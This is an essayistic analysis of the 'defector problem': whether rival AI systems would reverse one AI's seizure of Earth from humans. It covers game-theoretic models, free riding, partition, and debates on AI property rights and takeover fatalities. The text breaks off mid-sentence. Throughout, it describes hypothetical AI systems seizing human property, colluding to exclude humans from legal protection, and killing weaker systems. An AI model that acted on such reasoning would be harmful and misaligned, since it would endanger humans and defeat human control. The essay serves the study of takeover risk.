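# The defector problem in collective AI enforcement of a human reserve

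## What the defector problem is

The defector problem is the question of whether, if one powerful AI system took Earth from humans, other such systems would make it give Earth back. The question applies to a possible future in which several of these systems share the world with humans and have either agreed to leave Earth and other human property to humans or settled into doing so without a formal treaty.

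The *human reserve* is Earth and anything else the arrangement leaves to humans. The *defector* is the AI system that takes all or part of the reserve. An *enforcer* is any other AI system that could help punish the defector or force it out, whether or not it does.

The question matters to anyone who hopes that rival AI systems will keep each other honest toward humans. Daniel Filan raised it with Guive Assadi, a writer who argues for giving AI systems property rights, in the podcast interview *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Filan imagined that each AI system has perhaps a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and worried that a first seizure would set off others. Assadi granted that this could happen, but thought that AI systems might police one another, because a seizure would undermine the property system they all rely on. If a hundred systems each have a 0.5% chance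 and choose independently, there is roughly a 39% chance that at least one tries, and the arrangement can then depend entirely on how the others respond.

### What the scenario assumes

The scenario needs several AI systems of comparable power, none of which can defeat the rest combined. If one could, the others would be unable to enforce the reserve against it. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, accepts that an AI that could kill all humans by itself and build advanced technology within days would have no practical reason to leave anybody's property alone. He puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software, the usual route to such a system, at 5 to 10%.

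The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of how one system could end up alone. One AI starts its rise before another. The leader needs time to prepare an attack (AT), and the follower needs time to prepare a defense (DT) but starts late by the lag between them (LT). The leader wins outright whenever AT < LT + DT. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defense takes 15, the leader wins outright with a lag of 20 days but not with a lag of 10. As an illustration, they assign probabilities to someone who expects a lag of months, attacks that take days to prepare and defenses that take about half as long. On those probabilities, the chance that only one system survives is at least 92%. That figure depends on guesses, and the simple version of the model has only two AI systems and no bargaining, so no other system can help the follower. Still, the model shows how much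 collective enforcement depends on the AIs having comparable power.

The enforcers must also stay separate. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on extinction from AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that several AI systems might build one successor to represent all their goals, or might merge their minds to avoid wasteful competition. It also treats copies that work toward the same end as pieces of a single AI. That seems the right way to count here, so a million such copies of the defector would count as one AI.

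The scenario assumes that humans cannot defend the reserve themselves. According to *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, they would have no way to punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes humans and AI without a third-party enforcer as living in statelessness. Assadi is less sure that humans would be helpless. He pointed out to Filan that insurgents often inflict losses on a stronger enemy, and that humans could blow up some of what the AI systems want. If humans could make the AI systems lose more than they gained by taking Earth, they would need no help.

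The last assumption is that in most of the AI systems, care for humans is absent, weak or unknown. If the systems reliably cared about humans, the problem would be mild, because a seizure would be unlikely and the others would have a reason to reverse it that did not depend on their own advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, and argue that a large population of such systems is safer than a single one because a tenth of them would be advocates for humans. But with only four potential enforcers and independent 10% chances, the probability that at least one shares humanity's values is about 34%, and a single one may be too weak to act. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* also warns that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not thereby 95% nice, so good behavior today does not settle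 whether a system cares about humans.

### What the enforcers can do

Once the defector holds Earth, the enforcers have four choices. They can ignore the seizure and keep dealing with the defector as before. They can punish it without restoring anything, for instance by refusing to trade with it or taking some of its other property. They can carry out a *restoration*, which means removing the defector and returning the reserve to humans. Or they can agree on a *partition*, in which the AI systems divide the reserve among themselves.

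Most of these responses leave the people on Earth in much the same position. If the enforcers look away, humans have one new owner, and if Earth is partitioned, they have several. Punishment may hurt the defector badly, and may satisfy the enforcers that nobody will dare to rob them, but it lets the defector keep Earth. Only restoration gives humans anything back, but it cannot revive anyone the defector has killed, and it is impossible if no humans are left.

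A threat that prevents the seizure is therefore worth more to humans than any rescue. Let Earth be worth one unit to the defector, let *p* be the chance that the enforcers restore it, and let *f* be the further penalty they impose when they do. Ignoring any losses from the seizure itself, the defector's expected gain is (1 − *p*) − *p* × *f*, which falls to zero when *p* reaches 1/(1 + *f*). Restoration has to be certain if there is no further penalty, but a 20% chance is enough if the penalty is four units. A threat of punishment without restoration could also deter the defector if the expected penalty exceeded the value of Earth, but if it failed, carrying it out would not help humans.

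### Why enforcement is a problem for a group

Enforcers that take part in restoration give something up to do so. The benefits to AI systems, a weaker defector and a rule backed by enforcement, go to all the enforcers, including those that did not take part. Economists call this kind of benefit a *public good*, which people enjoy whether or not they helped provide it. A night watchman on a street of shops provides one, since a burglar who avoids the street avoids every shop on it. *Free riding* is enjoying the benefit while leaving others to provide it, as a baker on that street does if she never pays toward the watchman's wages.

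Her reasoning makes some sense, because if the other shops pay, she gets a watchman anyway, and if they don't, her money alone won't hire one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces the difficulty to three conditions: what each member gets depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member loses more by contributing than the contribution brings back to them, and one member's choice hardly affects anyone else's. The difficulty is greatest in large groups. The entry quotes David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, while a thousand people will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. A handful of AI systems seems closer to the two neighbors than to the thousand, which is a point in favor of enforcement.

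*Second-order free riding* means obeying a rule but not helping to punish those who break it. An example is a shopkeeper who always contributes to the watchman but never joins the others in confronting the baker who doesn't. This is the temptation that matters in the AI case, because we assume the enforcers have left Earth alone themselves. It may be easier to overcome than it sounds. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found that cooperation in enforcing a rule is surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in keeping it.

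Groups can also fail to coordinate when everyone is willing. Two friends who agree to meet "at the cathedral" may miss each other if the town has two. If only one is famous, they will probably both go there. The famous cathedral is a *focal point*, a solution that people choose because each expects the others to find it obvious. Assadi thinks that secure property is a focal point too, and that AI systems that develop under human property law would keep to it. But there may be more than one focal point. "Owners keep what they own" is an obvious rule, and so is "AI systems keep what they own", which Assadi himself lists among the alternatives he has to argue against.

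How much an enforcer would give up to reverse a seizure depends on what it loses if the seizure stands. Suppose a stranger breaks into the florist's shop, throws her out and moves in.

- The baker may mind because she is fond of the florist. In the AI case this is the *direct stake*: what an enforcer loses from harm to humans because it cares about them.
- She may mind because the stranger is a rival baker, who now has two shops to her one. This is the *power stake*: what an enforcer loses because the defector has grown stronger relative to it.
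- Or she may expect the stranger to come for her own shop next. This is the *precedent stake*: what an enforcer loses because an unpunished seizure makes a seizure of its own property more likely.

Only the direct stake concerns the florist's welfare. An enforcer motivated by the power stake would be content for the defector to lose Earth to anyone, including the enforcer itself.

### A running example

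Five AI systems, A to E, each hold 20 units of resources. Earth is worth one unit and belongs to humans. System A seizes Earth, and B, C, D and E must respond. The units measure usefulness to AI systems, so Earth counts as only one even though it is nearly everything the humans have.

| Response | System A | Each of B to E | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the seizure | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Ignore | 21 | 20 | 0 |
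| Punish without restoring | 21 minus the penalty | 20 minus its share of the cost | 0 |
| Restore | 20 minus any losses | 20 minus its share of the cost | 1 |
| Partition into five equal parts | 20.2 | 20.2 | 0 |

The enforcers have 80 units against A's 21, so together they should win easily. No single enforcer can count on beating A, which is now 5% stronger than each of them, but any two have 40 units between them, nearly twice what A has. If resources translate directly into force, restoration needs a coalition but not every enforcer, and each can hope to be one of the two that don't take part.

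The table doesn't specify how many resources enforcement would use. If A backs down at the first joint warning, it uses almost none. If A fights and the enforcers lose just 2% of their resources, they have used 1.6 units to return something worth one unit to somebody else. One unit in 101 also overstates Earth's share. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares a request for Earth's sunlight to asking a man with $170 billion for $77.

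### Three reasons for doubt

Free riding is the most familiar worry. Even if B, C, D and E would all prefer A gone from Earth, each would rather that two of the others removed it. They may wait for one another until A is entrenched or no humans are left to rescue.

A second doubt is that the enforcers may have too little at stake for free riding to arise, since it requires a project that the participants want to succeed. The direct stake may be zero, and the power stake in the example is one unit on top of twenty. Assadi rests much of his case on the precedent stake, but If Anyone Builds It denies that it would amount to much. Someone who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his own barn does not conclude that the man is a thief. AI systems might likewise see no connection between robbing humans and robbing each other, particularly if they can check by inspecting one another's minds. Whether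 they would distinguish the two is perhaps the most important open question, because only the precedent stake could be large for a system with no interest in humans and no fear of A's extra unit.

Partition is a different kind of obstacle because it would remain even if the enforcers cooperated perfectly. The essay *a common sense case for mutually misaligned agis allying* describes a tribe whose land attracts two industrial nations that hate each other. A clever member of the tribe tries to play the nations off against each other. But the nations talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, and they find that a bargain over the territory suits both better than anything the tribe can offer. In the running example, an equal partition gives each enforcer 0.2 units without any fighting, while restoration gives it no part of Earth. Better coordination among AI systems would help against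 free riding, but it would also make partition easier to reach.

Several kinds of indirect evidence bear on these doubts. Arguments by writers on AI can identify motives an enforcer might have, and estimates of what Earth is worth to an AI system can indicate roughly how strong those motives might be. Formal models can show when enforcers would act, given what they stand to gain and lose, and when they would do better to divide the reserve. Laboratory experiments can test whether people will pay to punish a wrong done to somebody else, and similar experiments with AI agents can test systems more like the enforcers. The history of seized states includes cases where powerful governments, with no authority above them, had to decide whether freeing a weak country was worth the effort.

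## What writers on AI have argued about rivals protecting human property

Writers on AI have argued mostly about the precedent stake, though they don't use the term. Some think it would protect humans and others doubt it, but neither side assumes that AI systems will be kind, and both accept that humans may one day have no useful work to offer. They disagree about whether AI systems could adopt the rule "AI systems keep what they own and humans don't" and go no further.

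### The case for protection

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson asks what people would look for in a new country if they had to leave their own. They would want to find useful work, buy good things cheaply and not worry much about thieves. They probably wouldn't study how its inhabitants answer surveys about values. He thinks people should judge future robots by the same standards. While robots are about as capable as humans, they should be productive and law-abiding. Once they are far more capable, the choice is more like choosing a country to retire in, because humans would live on what they own and would mainly need the robots to respect their property.

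Hanson expects human property to be safe if AI systems keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they use with humans, because robbing a human would then break the AI systems' own law. His argument depends almost entirely on that condition, and the essay gives little reason why AI systems would meet it. They might have one law for each other and another, or none, for humans.

Strong AI systems might keep a common law because it protects them from one another. In a group with no law, where nobody is stronger than everyone else combined, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms. The fighting harms everyone, including those who are winning. A common law can prevent this if nearly everyone commits in advance to side with the victim whenever one party tries to dominate another. Anyone strong enough to rob a neighbor then faces a much stronger opponent.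 Humans could be almost powerless under such a law and still be safe, because their safety would depend on the balance of power among the strong.

A lone defector has little chance against such an arrangement, but systems that together hold a majority of the power could agree to exclude humans from its protection. In the running example, any three of the five systems would be enough. Legalizing the robbery of humans first would make no difference, because the majority would still have abandoned the commitment to side with victims. Such a majority faces two obstacles, neither of which depends on human psychology.

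Recruiting is dangerous because a plotter has to reveal the plan to enough others to make a majority. Any of them can report it, and they have good reason to, since they may be punished for keeping quiet. The more plotters there are, the more likely someone is to notice, and the more harshly the rest will respond.

The other obstacle is that a successful plot sets a precedent. The winners now live in a smaller group with a record of robbing its minorities. The next plot will attract members more easily, and some of the winners must expect to be its targets. If systems A, B and C divided Earth, each might gain a third of a unit. For a system that holds 20 units, that gain is not worth it if the precedent raises its own chance of losing everything by more than about 1.7 percentage points. A few of the strongest systems may be confident of always being on the winning side, but they still need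 partners from among the rest.

Human law works tolerably well, but it is hard to know how much of that would carry over to AI, since people also leave the weak alone out of pity or because nobody else is robbing them. The fact that sociopaths mostly obey the law doesn't show how a society of sociopaths would fare, because they live among people with more conscience. A better test is how people treat those whom few would feel bad about robbing, such as criminals, despised minorities and the dead. Some of them fare terribly, though perhaps not as badly as they would without law.

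Assadi makes the most detailed case for protection, using Alaska as his main example. The non-federal property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could take it. They have the votes to amend the Constitution, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi accepts that they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but he thinks the consequences matter more. Everyone else would wonder whether their property would be taken next. People would stop working and investing, so even those who kept all their property would find less to buy.

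As evidence that attacks on property ruin economies, he told Filan that Russia's industrial output fell by 80% and its grain harvest by 40% after the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from nearly everyone who had any. The relevant case for AI systems is one in which the powerful rob a single group that anyone can tell apart from the rest.

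Filan had a related doubt about whether the Alaska example applies to humans among far more capable AI systems. Americans from other states are in much the same position as Alaskans, so a robbery in Alaska would threaten them too. Alaskans would also fight back, and they do useful work. None of these things may be true of humans in a world of such systems.

Assadi replies that secure property doesn't depend on affection, shared values or the balance of power. It doesn't depend on human instinct either. Hunter-gatherers typically made good hunters share their kills, and they mocked, shunned and sometimes murdered those who refused. If humans had to learn to respect private property, AI systems could learn to respect it too. But the hunters' example also suggests that a group can enforce quite different property rules just as firmly.

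### The case against

If Anyone Builds It grants, for the sake of argument, that AI systems might have a society with property and laws, but doubts that humans would have a place in it. Two AI systems can agree not to touch each other's things without negotiating first, and they don't need to agree that most of Earth belongs to humans, who couldn't put up much of a fight. Humans would not count as owners, just as a farmer does not treat a hen as the owner of her eggs.

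The same page describes an imaginary city whose founding law puts mice in charge. The mice make the big decisions by running across a board with the options written on it, and they own most of the property. The humans in the city would predictably end up with nearly all the power, though nobody could predict when the arrangement would end or what would replace it. If a law can't long keep most of a city's property with those least able to use or defend it, the human reserve is at risk even if every AI system sincerely agreed to it.

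Assadi thinks that comparisons with animals leave out the main difference, which is that AI systems and humans can talk to each other. He draws on the writer Katja Grace, who argued that people don't trade with ants mainly because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might trade with them for work such as cleaning the insides of pipes. Assadi adds that a gap in sophistication doesn't have to lead to robbery. Amazon has software and legal resources that a man selling ice cream on a beach lacks, but it doesn't take his ice cream.

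But police and courts protect the ice cream seller. His case shows that sophisticated agents may leave simpler ones alone where somebody enforces the law, and it is uncertain whether anybody would enforce it among AI systems.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that the strong talk to each other far more often than to the weak. It uses this to explain why oligarchs who hate and fear each other still exploit the same population together, and why rival colonial powers have done the same.

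In its story of the tribe and the two industrial nations, the tribe offers one nation a real advantage by helping it trap the other. Before that nation next meets the tribe, it meets its rival many times. It hints at the offer to win some small point, the rival becomes suspicious, and the trap loses some of its value. After a few rounds of this, the rival knows the tribe's plan and makes a better offer, and the tribe has no chance to improve its own. The two nations feel no loyalty to each other, and at first neither intends to cheat the tribe, but every round of talks gives them another chance to adjust the terms in the tribe's absence.

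This is a serious problem for any plan in which humans gain protection by playing AI systems off against each other. Assadi's argument is less vulnerable to it, because he has AI systems protecting human property for their own reasons, without humans having to negotiate. Still, frequent talks among the powerful systems would make it easier for them to agree to exclude humans from that protection. Systems that meet constantly on other business could gradually form a majority for doing so, even if a majority that had to plot in secret might never form.

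A reader commenting below the essay objects that AI systems with some concern for humans would find each other first and form a coalition around that concern, and that the rest would band together only in response. That would help humans a good deal, but it depends on enough of the powerful systems themselves caring about humans.

### Whether seizures would stop at humans

Suppose system A has taken Earth, and B, C, D and E are trying to work out what rule it followed. If A takes from whoever can't stop it, any of them that falls behind may be next. If A takes only from humans, none of them is in danger. The seizure looks the same in both cases, so how much they have at stake in the precedent depends on which rule they infer.

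A clear boundary between humans and AI systems makes the comforting answer more plausible, but it also weakens both obstacles that keep a majority from robbing a minority. Plotters don't have to recruit in secret if every AI system can see where the sides would form and expects the others to join its own. They can coordinate without sending a message that anyone could report. A successful robbery also sets less of a precedent if no similar boundary divides the AI systems themselves, because robbing humans can then pass for a special case. Anyone who trusts law to protect humans has to concede this, and the concession is damaging because few boundaries are more obvious than the one between humans and AI systems.

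Responding to a rule that protects only AI systems, Assadi argues in part that most natural divisions don't lead to war, let alone to wars of extermination, and that mixed coalitions of humans and AI systems are at least as likely as a coalition of one kind against the other. That may be right, but the defector problem can arise without a war between humans and AI systems if one AI system seizes human property and the others decide that the seizure doesn't concern them.

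His other answer is that such judgments can be wrong. Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor behind the lines that begin "First they came for", at first supported Hitler and had no objection to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. He had assumed he knew where the boundary was, but the regime decided who counted as a Jew. The boundary between humans and AI systems would probably be harder to move, although there would be awkward cases, such as digital emulations of humans, which Filan would count as human.

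The most developed argument that the line wouldn't hold came up in the interview. Assadi asked Filan to imagine three grades of AI, which he called A, B and C. They are called junior, middle and senior here to avoid confusion with systems A to E. All three do some of the economy's work, and humans do none. If humans lose everything they own, the juniors will see that they are now at the bottom.

Filan thought there was still an obvious place to stop taking property. The juniors do useful work and the humans don't, so the others could exclude only the humans. Assadi replied that newer systems will one day do all the juniors' work better, and the juniors will then have nothing but their saved property, as the humans did. A rule that those who don't work lose what they own is bad for anyone who expects to stop working. The middle systems can reason the same way, and so can the seniors if better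 systems are coming.

This argument assumes that AI keeps improving long after humans have dropped out of the economy. Filan found that plausible, but could imagine a point at which nobody can get any more out of each atom of matter. Assadi suggested that changing fashions might still make AI systems obsolete. An AI that excels at making rubber bracelets could lose its living when the craze for them passes, even if engineering can't improve any further. Assadi also wondered why humans couldn't avoid obsolescence through constant upgrades if AI systems could. Filan expected AI systems to be much easier to upgrade, because their makers can design them for it.

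Some AI systems might be the best there will ever be, and so have no reason to fear becoming obsolete. Filan considered a case in which such systems do 60% of the work and lesser AI systems do the other 40%. Assadi thought that if the top systems seized human property, the lesser ones might go on a kind of general strike, or at least demand higher wages, and that the top systems could lose more from this than they gained.

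Filan pointed out that the top systems could kill the lesser ones too, take their computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi replied that the victims could wreck their own data centers first, and that an economy may always need small, cheap models for repetitive jobs, in which case the victors would have to build new ones. Both agreed that whether computers will stay so easy to break is an open question.

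All this gives most AI systems reason to fear the rule "the useful keep their property", but not the rule "AI systems keep their property". An obsolete junior system is still an AI, so the second rule would let it keep its savings and its share of what humans used to own. It has reason to object to the seizure of human property only if it doubts that the stronger systems will keep following that rule once it has nothing to offer them.

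A junior AI system probably should doubt that the robbery would stop with humans. Humans would be worth robbing because they have property and can't defend it, and the same will be true of obsolete AI systems. *If Anyone Builds It* expects AIs to inspect each other's minds, which might reassure the junior, but the ability to inspect presumably varies. Assadi observes that less sophisticated parties may be unable to check what more sophisticated ones have built. A junior that tries to inspect a system ten generations newer may be little better off than a human. In that case, the parties at risk are those that can't check the others, and more AI systems join them as AI improves.

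Human behavior is discouraging evidence on whether the thought "we could be next" restrains anyone. People expect to share the world with far more capable beings, and could decide to treat animals as they would like those beings to treat humans. Yet Filan pointed out that most people eat pigs. Assadi replied that the thought has never occurred to most people, whereas every AI will know that newer ones are coming. But Filan's impression was that vegetarians are a minority even among people who work on risks from AI, who have surely had the thought.

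Assadi also objected that animals kill each other and sometimes kill people, so they don't keep their side of any bargain. Filan answered that the argument never relied on reciprocity. The strong are supposed to spare the weak because they fear someone stronger, regardless of how the pigs behave. Filan's answer seems more convincing. Still, in Assadi's favor, an AI that owns property and has just watched the previous owners lose theirs has a more concrete worry than a person deciding whether to eat meat.

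Even if he is right about the worry, the systems with most reason to fear being next are the weakest, and enforcement depends on the strongest. This problem doesn't show up in the running example because all five systems are equal. Suppose instead that they hold 35, 35, 15, 10 and 5 units. If the two largest are confident that they will stay on top, they can treat humans as a special case, and the other three have only 30 units between them to stop them. Their best option would be to strike, which works only as long as the two largest need their labor.

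### What could blur the line

Assadi guesses that AI systems are most likely to expropriate humans if a powerful and sharply separate society of them suddenly encounters human society. Slow progress makes that less likely. AI systems are far ahead of humans at some tasks and behind at others, so he expects a long period in which both work under human property law. By the time human labor is worthless, the AI systems would be stuck with that law. Filan asked him to compare one AI that pulls ahead slowly with twenty that take off very fast. He thought both were worse than gradual progress among many AIs, but better than a single AI that moves fast.

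Rapid AI progress could also work in humans' favor, as long as there are several systems. If each generation of AI is dominant for only a few months, its members have a pressing reason to care how the next generation treats those it has surpassed.

Proposals to give AI systems property rights aim at the same problem. Assadi would let them earn wages, refuse tasks, make contracts and own whatever humans can own. He would limit these rights to systems whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations, which in his view ruled out Claude 4.5 Opus, a leading model at the time. An AI with savings has something to lose if property becomes insecure. Without rights, an AI's obvious allies are the other AI systems in the same position, as in a slave revolt. In conversation, he guessed that the risk of an outcome like human extinction or enslavement was 5 to 10% if people take his advice, and perhaps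 twice that if they don't. He attributed much of the risk that remains if they take it to a single AI, or a closely coordinated society of them, racing ahead of everyone else.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, recommend a similar package: the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue over harms. Their model has two players, humans and AI. While the law treats an AI as property that its owner can shut down or reprogram, each side does best by attacking first, even though war would badly damage both. Contracts change this by making many small, profitable exchanges possible. If both sides expect enough of these exchanges, each gains more from peace than from winning a war, though each will still attack if it expects the other to.

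Unlike Assadi's argument, this one works only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans could have something to sell for a long time, because an AI with very valuable things to do may gain by leaving less valuable tasks to humans. They accept that AI rights would make no difference if an AI could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself and had no use for their labor.

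They also explain that humans and AI systems couldn't simply sign a contract not to destroy each other, because nobody would be around to sue after a breach. That follows in a model with two players, but rival AI systems would still be around, and property rights would give them an easy way to punish the defector, since they could confiscate its assets. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that human regulators can't deter an AI that has nothing to lose.

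*Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AI agents the autonomy they ask for and eventually many of the rights of human adults, including self-ownership. It acknowledges that this looks like a risky response to systems whose goals already seem to conflict with human goals.

These rights would blur the line between humans and AI systems only if both held them under the same law. The two bargaining systems in *If Anyone Builds It* respect each other's property and still leave humans out. Separate legal codes would make matters worse by marking the boundary for anyone planning a seizure. This is awkward for Salib and Goldstein, who want to attach special duties to AI rights, such as a ban on AI systems improving themselves without human oversight, reports on how they use computing power, and penalties that would seem severe for a human. These may be sensible precautions, but together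 they would put humans and AI systems in separate legal classes.

Mixed ownership looks more promising. Assadi hopes for many kinds of AI system, spread across organizations that also include humans. If humans own half of a mining company and system B owns the other half, system A can't seize the mine without robbing B. Trade and friendship between humans and AI systems would also help, as would humans merging with machines, because it would be less obvious who would side with whom. The protection lasts only while the holdings are hard to separate. A careful defector could use the list of shareholders to take only the humans' half of the company.

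The human reserve does badly by this standard. An agreement that leaves Earth to humans and everything else to AI systems divides property by location, so no enforcer owns anything on the human side, and seizing it robs only humans. If AI systems owned factories on Earth, and humans owned shares in what AI systems build elsewhere, the enforcers would have more reason to object to a seizure. But humans would then have less of the separate place that the reserve was meant to give them.

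### Who would do the enforcing

Most of these writers ask whether AI systems would respect human property but say little about who would bear the burden of restoring it. In his essay, Hanson urges people to create and preserve good law, but he doesn't discuss what the AI systems would have to give up to enforce it.

Assadi comes closest when he suggests that AI systems might police each other, but he doesn't explain how they would share the work. His general strike is part of an answer. An AI that fears for its savings may ask for higher wages without any agreement with others, but refusing to work costs the striker its income and achieves little unless many others join. Either might deter a seizure, but once one has happened, they punish the defector without restoring what was taken.

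The account of law as a joint commitment does more to address second-order free riding, because under it members who don't side with the victim face punishment. But somebody has to carry out that punishment as well. The threat is convincing when everyone already expects the others to carry it out, as people do in a country with working courts. AI systems that had never enforced anything together would have less reason to expect this, and it would be hard for them to start with a fight over Earth that could bring them heavy losses.

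In the running example, removing A might cost the four enforcers 1.6 units, or 0.4 each. An enforcer with 20 units and no other stake breaks even only if leaving A in place would raise its chance of losing everything by two percentage points. If it is sure that seizures will stop at humans, restoration is worth nothing to it. If it puts the increase at five points, restoration is worth one unit, but it would still save its 0.4 units if two of the others removed A without it.

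## How much each AI system would gain or lose over Earth

Whether 0.4 units is a lot to give up for restoration depends on Earth's value, which the running example assumed to be one unit out of 101. Earth would be worth far less than that to AI systems that had spread through the solar system, and far more to systems that had barely expanded beyond Earth.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

The simplest estimate compares the sunlight that reaches Earth with everything the Sun gives off. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so at Earth's distance its light is spread over a sphere with an area of 4π × distance². Earth intercepts the light crossing a disc with an area of π × radius². Earth's share of the light is therefore (radius ÷ (2 × distance))². Earth's radius is about 6.4 million meters and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion meters, so the share is roughly 4.5 parts in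 ten billion.

AI systems that wanted all the Sun's energy could surround it with solar collectors. Keeping Earth in daylight would then mean leaving a gap that let through about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* to refute the claim, made by some enthusiasts for rapid AI development, that superintelligences would hardly notice this loss and so would leave Earth alone. He compares the sunlight to $77 from a man with $170 billion, which is the same fraction. The man can easily afford $77, but he could make only about 2.2 billion such payments, and there are many more things than that to spend $77 on. Whether he pays depends on whether he wants what the money buys, and has little to do with how rich he is.

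Humans probably couldn't buy the sunlight either. Comparative advantage means that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but the stronger country could still gain more by taking the weaker one's land. To pay for their sunlight, humans would have to use it to make something that AI systems valued more than anything those systems could make with it.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the size of the solar system protects Earth. It doesn't show that AI systems would take Earth, because it leaves open whether they would care about humans, which Yudkowsky treats as a separate argument. If they did care, they could keep people alive on much less than the sunlight that reaches Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of that sunlight.

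### What sparing humans would cost

The main loss to AI systems from keeping humans alive may be a delay in growth rather than lost sunlight. Factories and power plants that multiplied as fast as possible would heat Earth, perhaps until the oceans boiled, so AI systems that wanted to keep humans alive might have to grow more slowly at first. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

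AI systems would lose very little in the long run from a delay that short. Most of the resources they could ever reach are in other galaxies, which the expansion of the universe carries out of range over billions of years. Redwood Research estimates that even preserving Earth, rather than just the people on it, would probably mean giving up less than a billionth of the total.

AI systems could keep people alive with fewer resources than the human reserve requires. They could wreck Earth's environment and house the survivors in a shelter. They could also keep humans only as *uploads*, copies of their minds that run on computers, which would take perhaps a trillionth of the total resources. An AI with a very slight concern for humans might choose one of these options, and the human reserve would be gone even though its inhabitants survived.

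Redwood Research guesses there is an 85% chance that AI systems which had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. They might care a little themselves, or somebody who cared might offer them something in return, possibly an alien civilization they met later. Redwood Research gives a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, several systems might be locked in an industrial race, or such a minor goal might never become a priority for any of them. That leaves roughly a 70% chance (85% × 80%) that slight motives exist and suffice. Redwood Research also sees perhaps a 30% chance of much stronger motives, above one part in a thousand. Its final estimates are a 15% chance that industrial growth kills everyone and a 25% chance of extinction from all causes after a takeover.

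These are quick guesses about a speculative subject, and the result depends mostly on the first one. A reader commenting below the notes put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Using that figure instead of 85% lowers the 70% estimate to about 10%.

Protecting Earth is also harder when AI systems decide separately than when they act as one. Redwood Research points out that even if some systems don't want rapid growth, it will happen if a few do, unless the systems coordinate or the others fight the ones that are expanding. If each of the five systems in the running example had an independent 70% chance of sparing Earth, the chance that all five would spare it would be only 17%. The five would probably be more alike than this assumes, but if even one is willing to take Earth, the kindness of the other four matters only if it leads them to intervene.

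### Whether AI systems would care even slightly

AI systems might be slightly kind to humans because it would take so little. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100, and people spend far more than that on animals that can do nothing for them. Most people would give up something small to spare a cow pain, even though nobody designed humans to be kind to cows and our ancestors probably gained nothing from it. AI systems learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for treating people well, so they seem at least as likely as humans to end up with some concern for the weak. They may also have many preferences instead of one simple goal, and the more they have, the more likely it is that one favors humans.

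Nate Soares has argued against this for years. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he accepts that plenty of horses remain even though cars have replaced them, but says they survive because some people like horses. An AI that liked humans would spare them too, but nobody yet knows how to build one. *Niceness is unnatural* explains why he doesn't expect such an AI to arise by accident. Human niceness depends on many details, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating people notice. A very different mind would differ in those details, and the result probably wouldn't look like niceness to us.

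*If Anyone Builds It* also supposes that an AI does spend a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish, and so destroy humanity the first time someone wished for it. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Its other preferences would also interfere. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to edit them first, much as people who want to preserve nature might still want to get rid of malaria mosquitoes.

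But humans, unlike mosquitoes, could object, and somebody who finds that a creature hates being helped will usually try something else. The human reserve also requires less of an AI than most hopes for the future do, because the AI only has to prefer leaving people alone to improving them, and it can do that without knowing what makes a human life go well. Neither side has shown that kindness at the level of one part in a billion is very likely or very unlikely, and it would be odd to be confident either way about such a faint preference in minds that nobody has built.

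### Whether competition would wear the caring away

Even if the first powerful AI systems cared slightly about humans, their successors might not. AI systems will build other AI systems, and those best at seizing resources and building successors that do the same will become more common. Concern for humans does nothing to help a system spread, so it could disappear after many generations unless the systems learned to restrain their competition while some of them still cared. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries more broadly that values most people would call good may lose out to "locust-like" ones, which pursue growth and power for their own sake.

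*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) points out, against this view, that human values themselves came out of harsh competition. Human kindness survived that competition, or perhaps grew out of it, so competition doesn't always destroy kindness. But AI systems may compete under very different conditions.

The more a trait handicaps an AI, the faster competition removes it. If an AI gives up a billionth of its resources to humans in every generation, after a million generations it has fallen only 0.1% behind a rival that gives nothing. Luck would easily outweigh a handicap that small. AI systems may also change less from one generation to the next than animals do, because computers can check copies against each other and correct errors.

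Stopping others from robbing humans takes far more resources than not robbing them. An AI that lost 2% of its resources in each generation by fighting for humans would have about half as much as its rivals after 34 generations. So competition might leave plenty of systems that wouldn't rob humans themselves, but very few that would use their resources to stop another system from doing it.

A patient AI could avoid the handicap by competing as ruthlessly as everyone else and acting on its concern for others only after the race. This is a good reason to think kind values could survive into the distant future, but the strategy would do little to help the people on Earth, who need protection during the race.

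### When an enforcer would act

An enforcer gains from restoration only if

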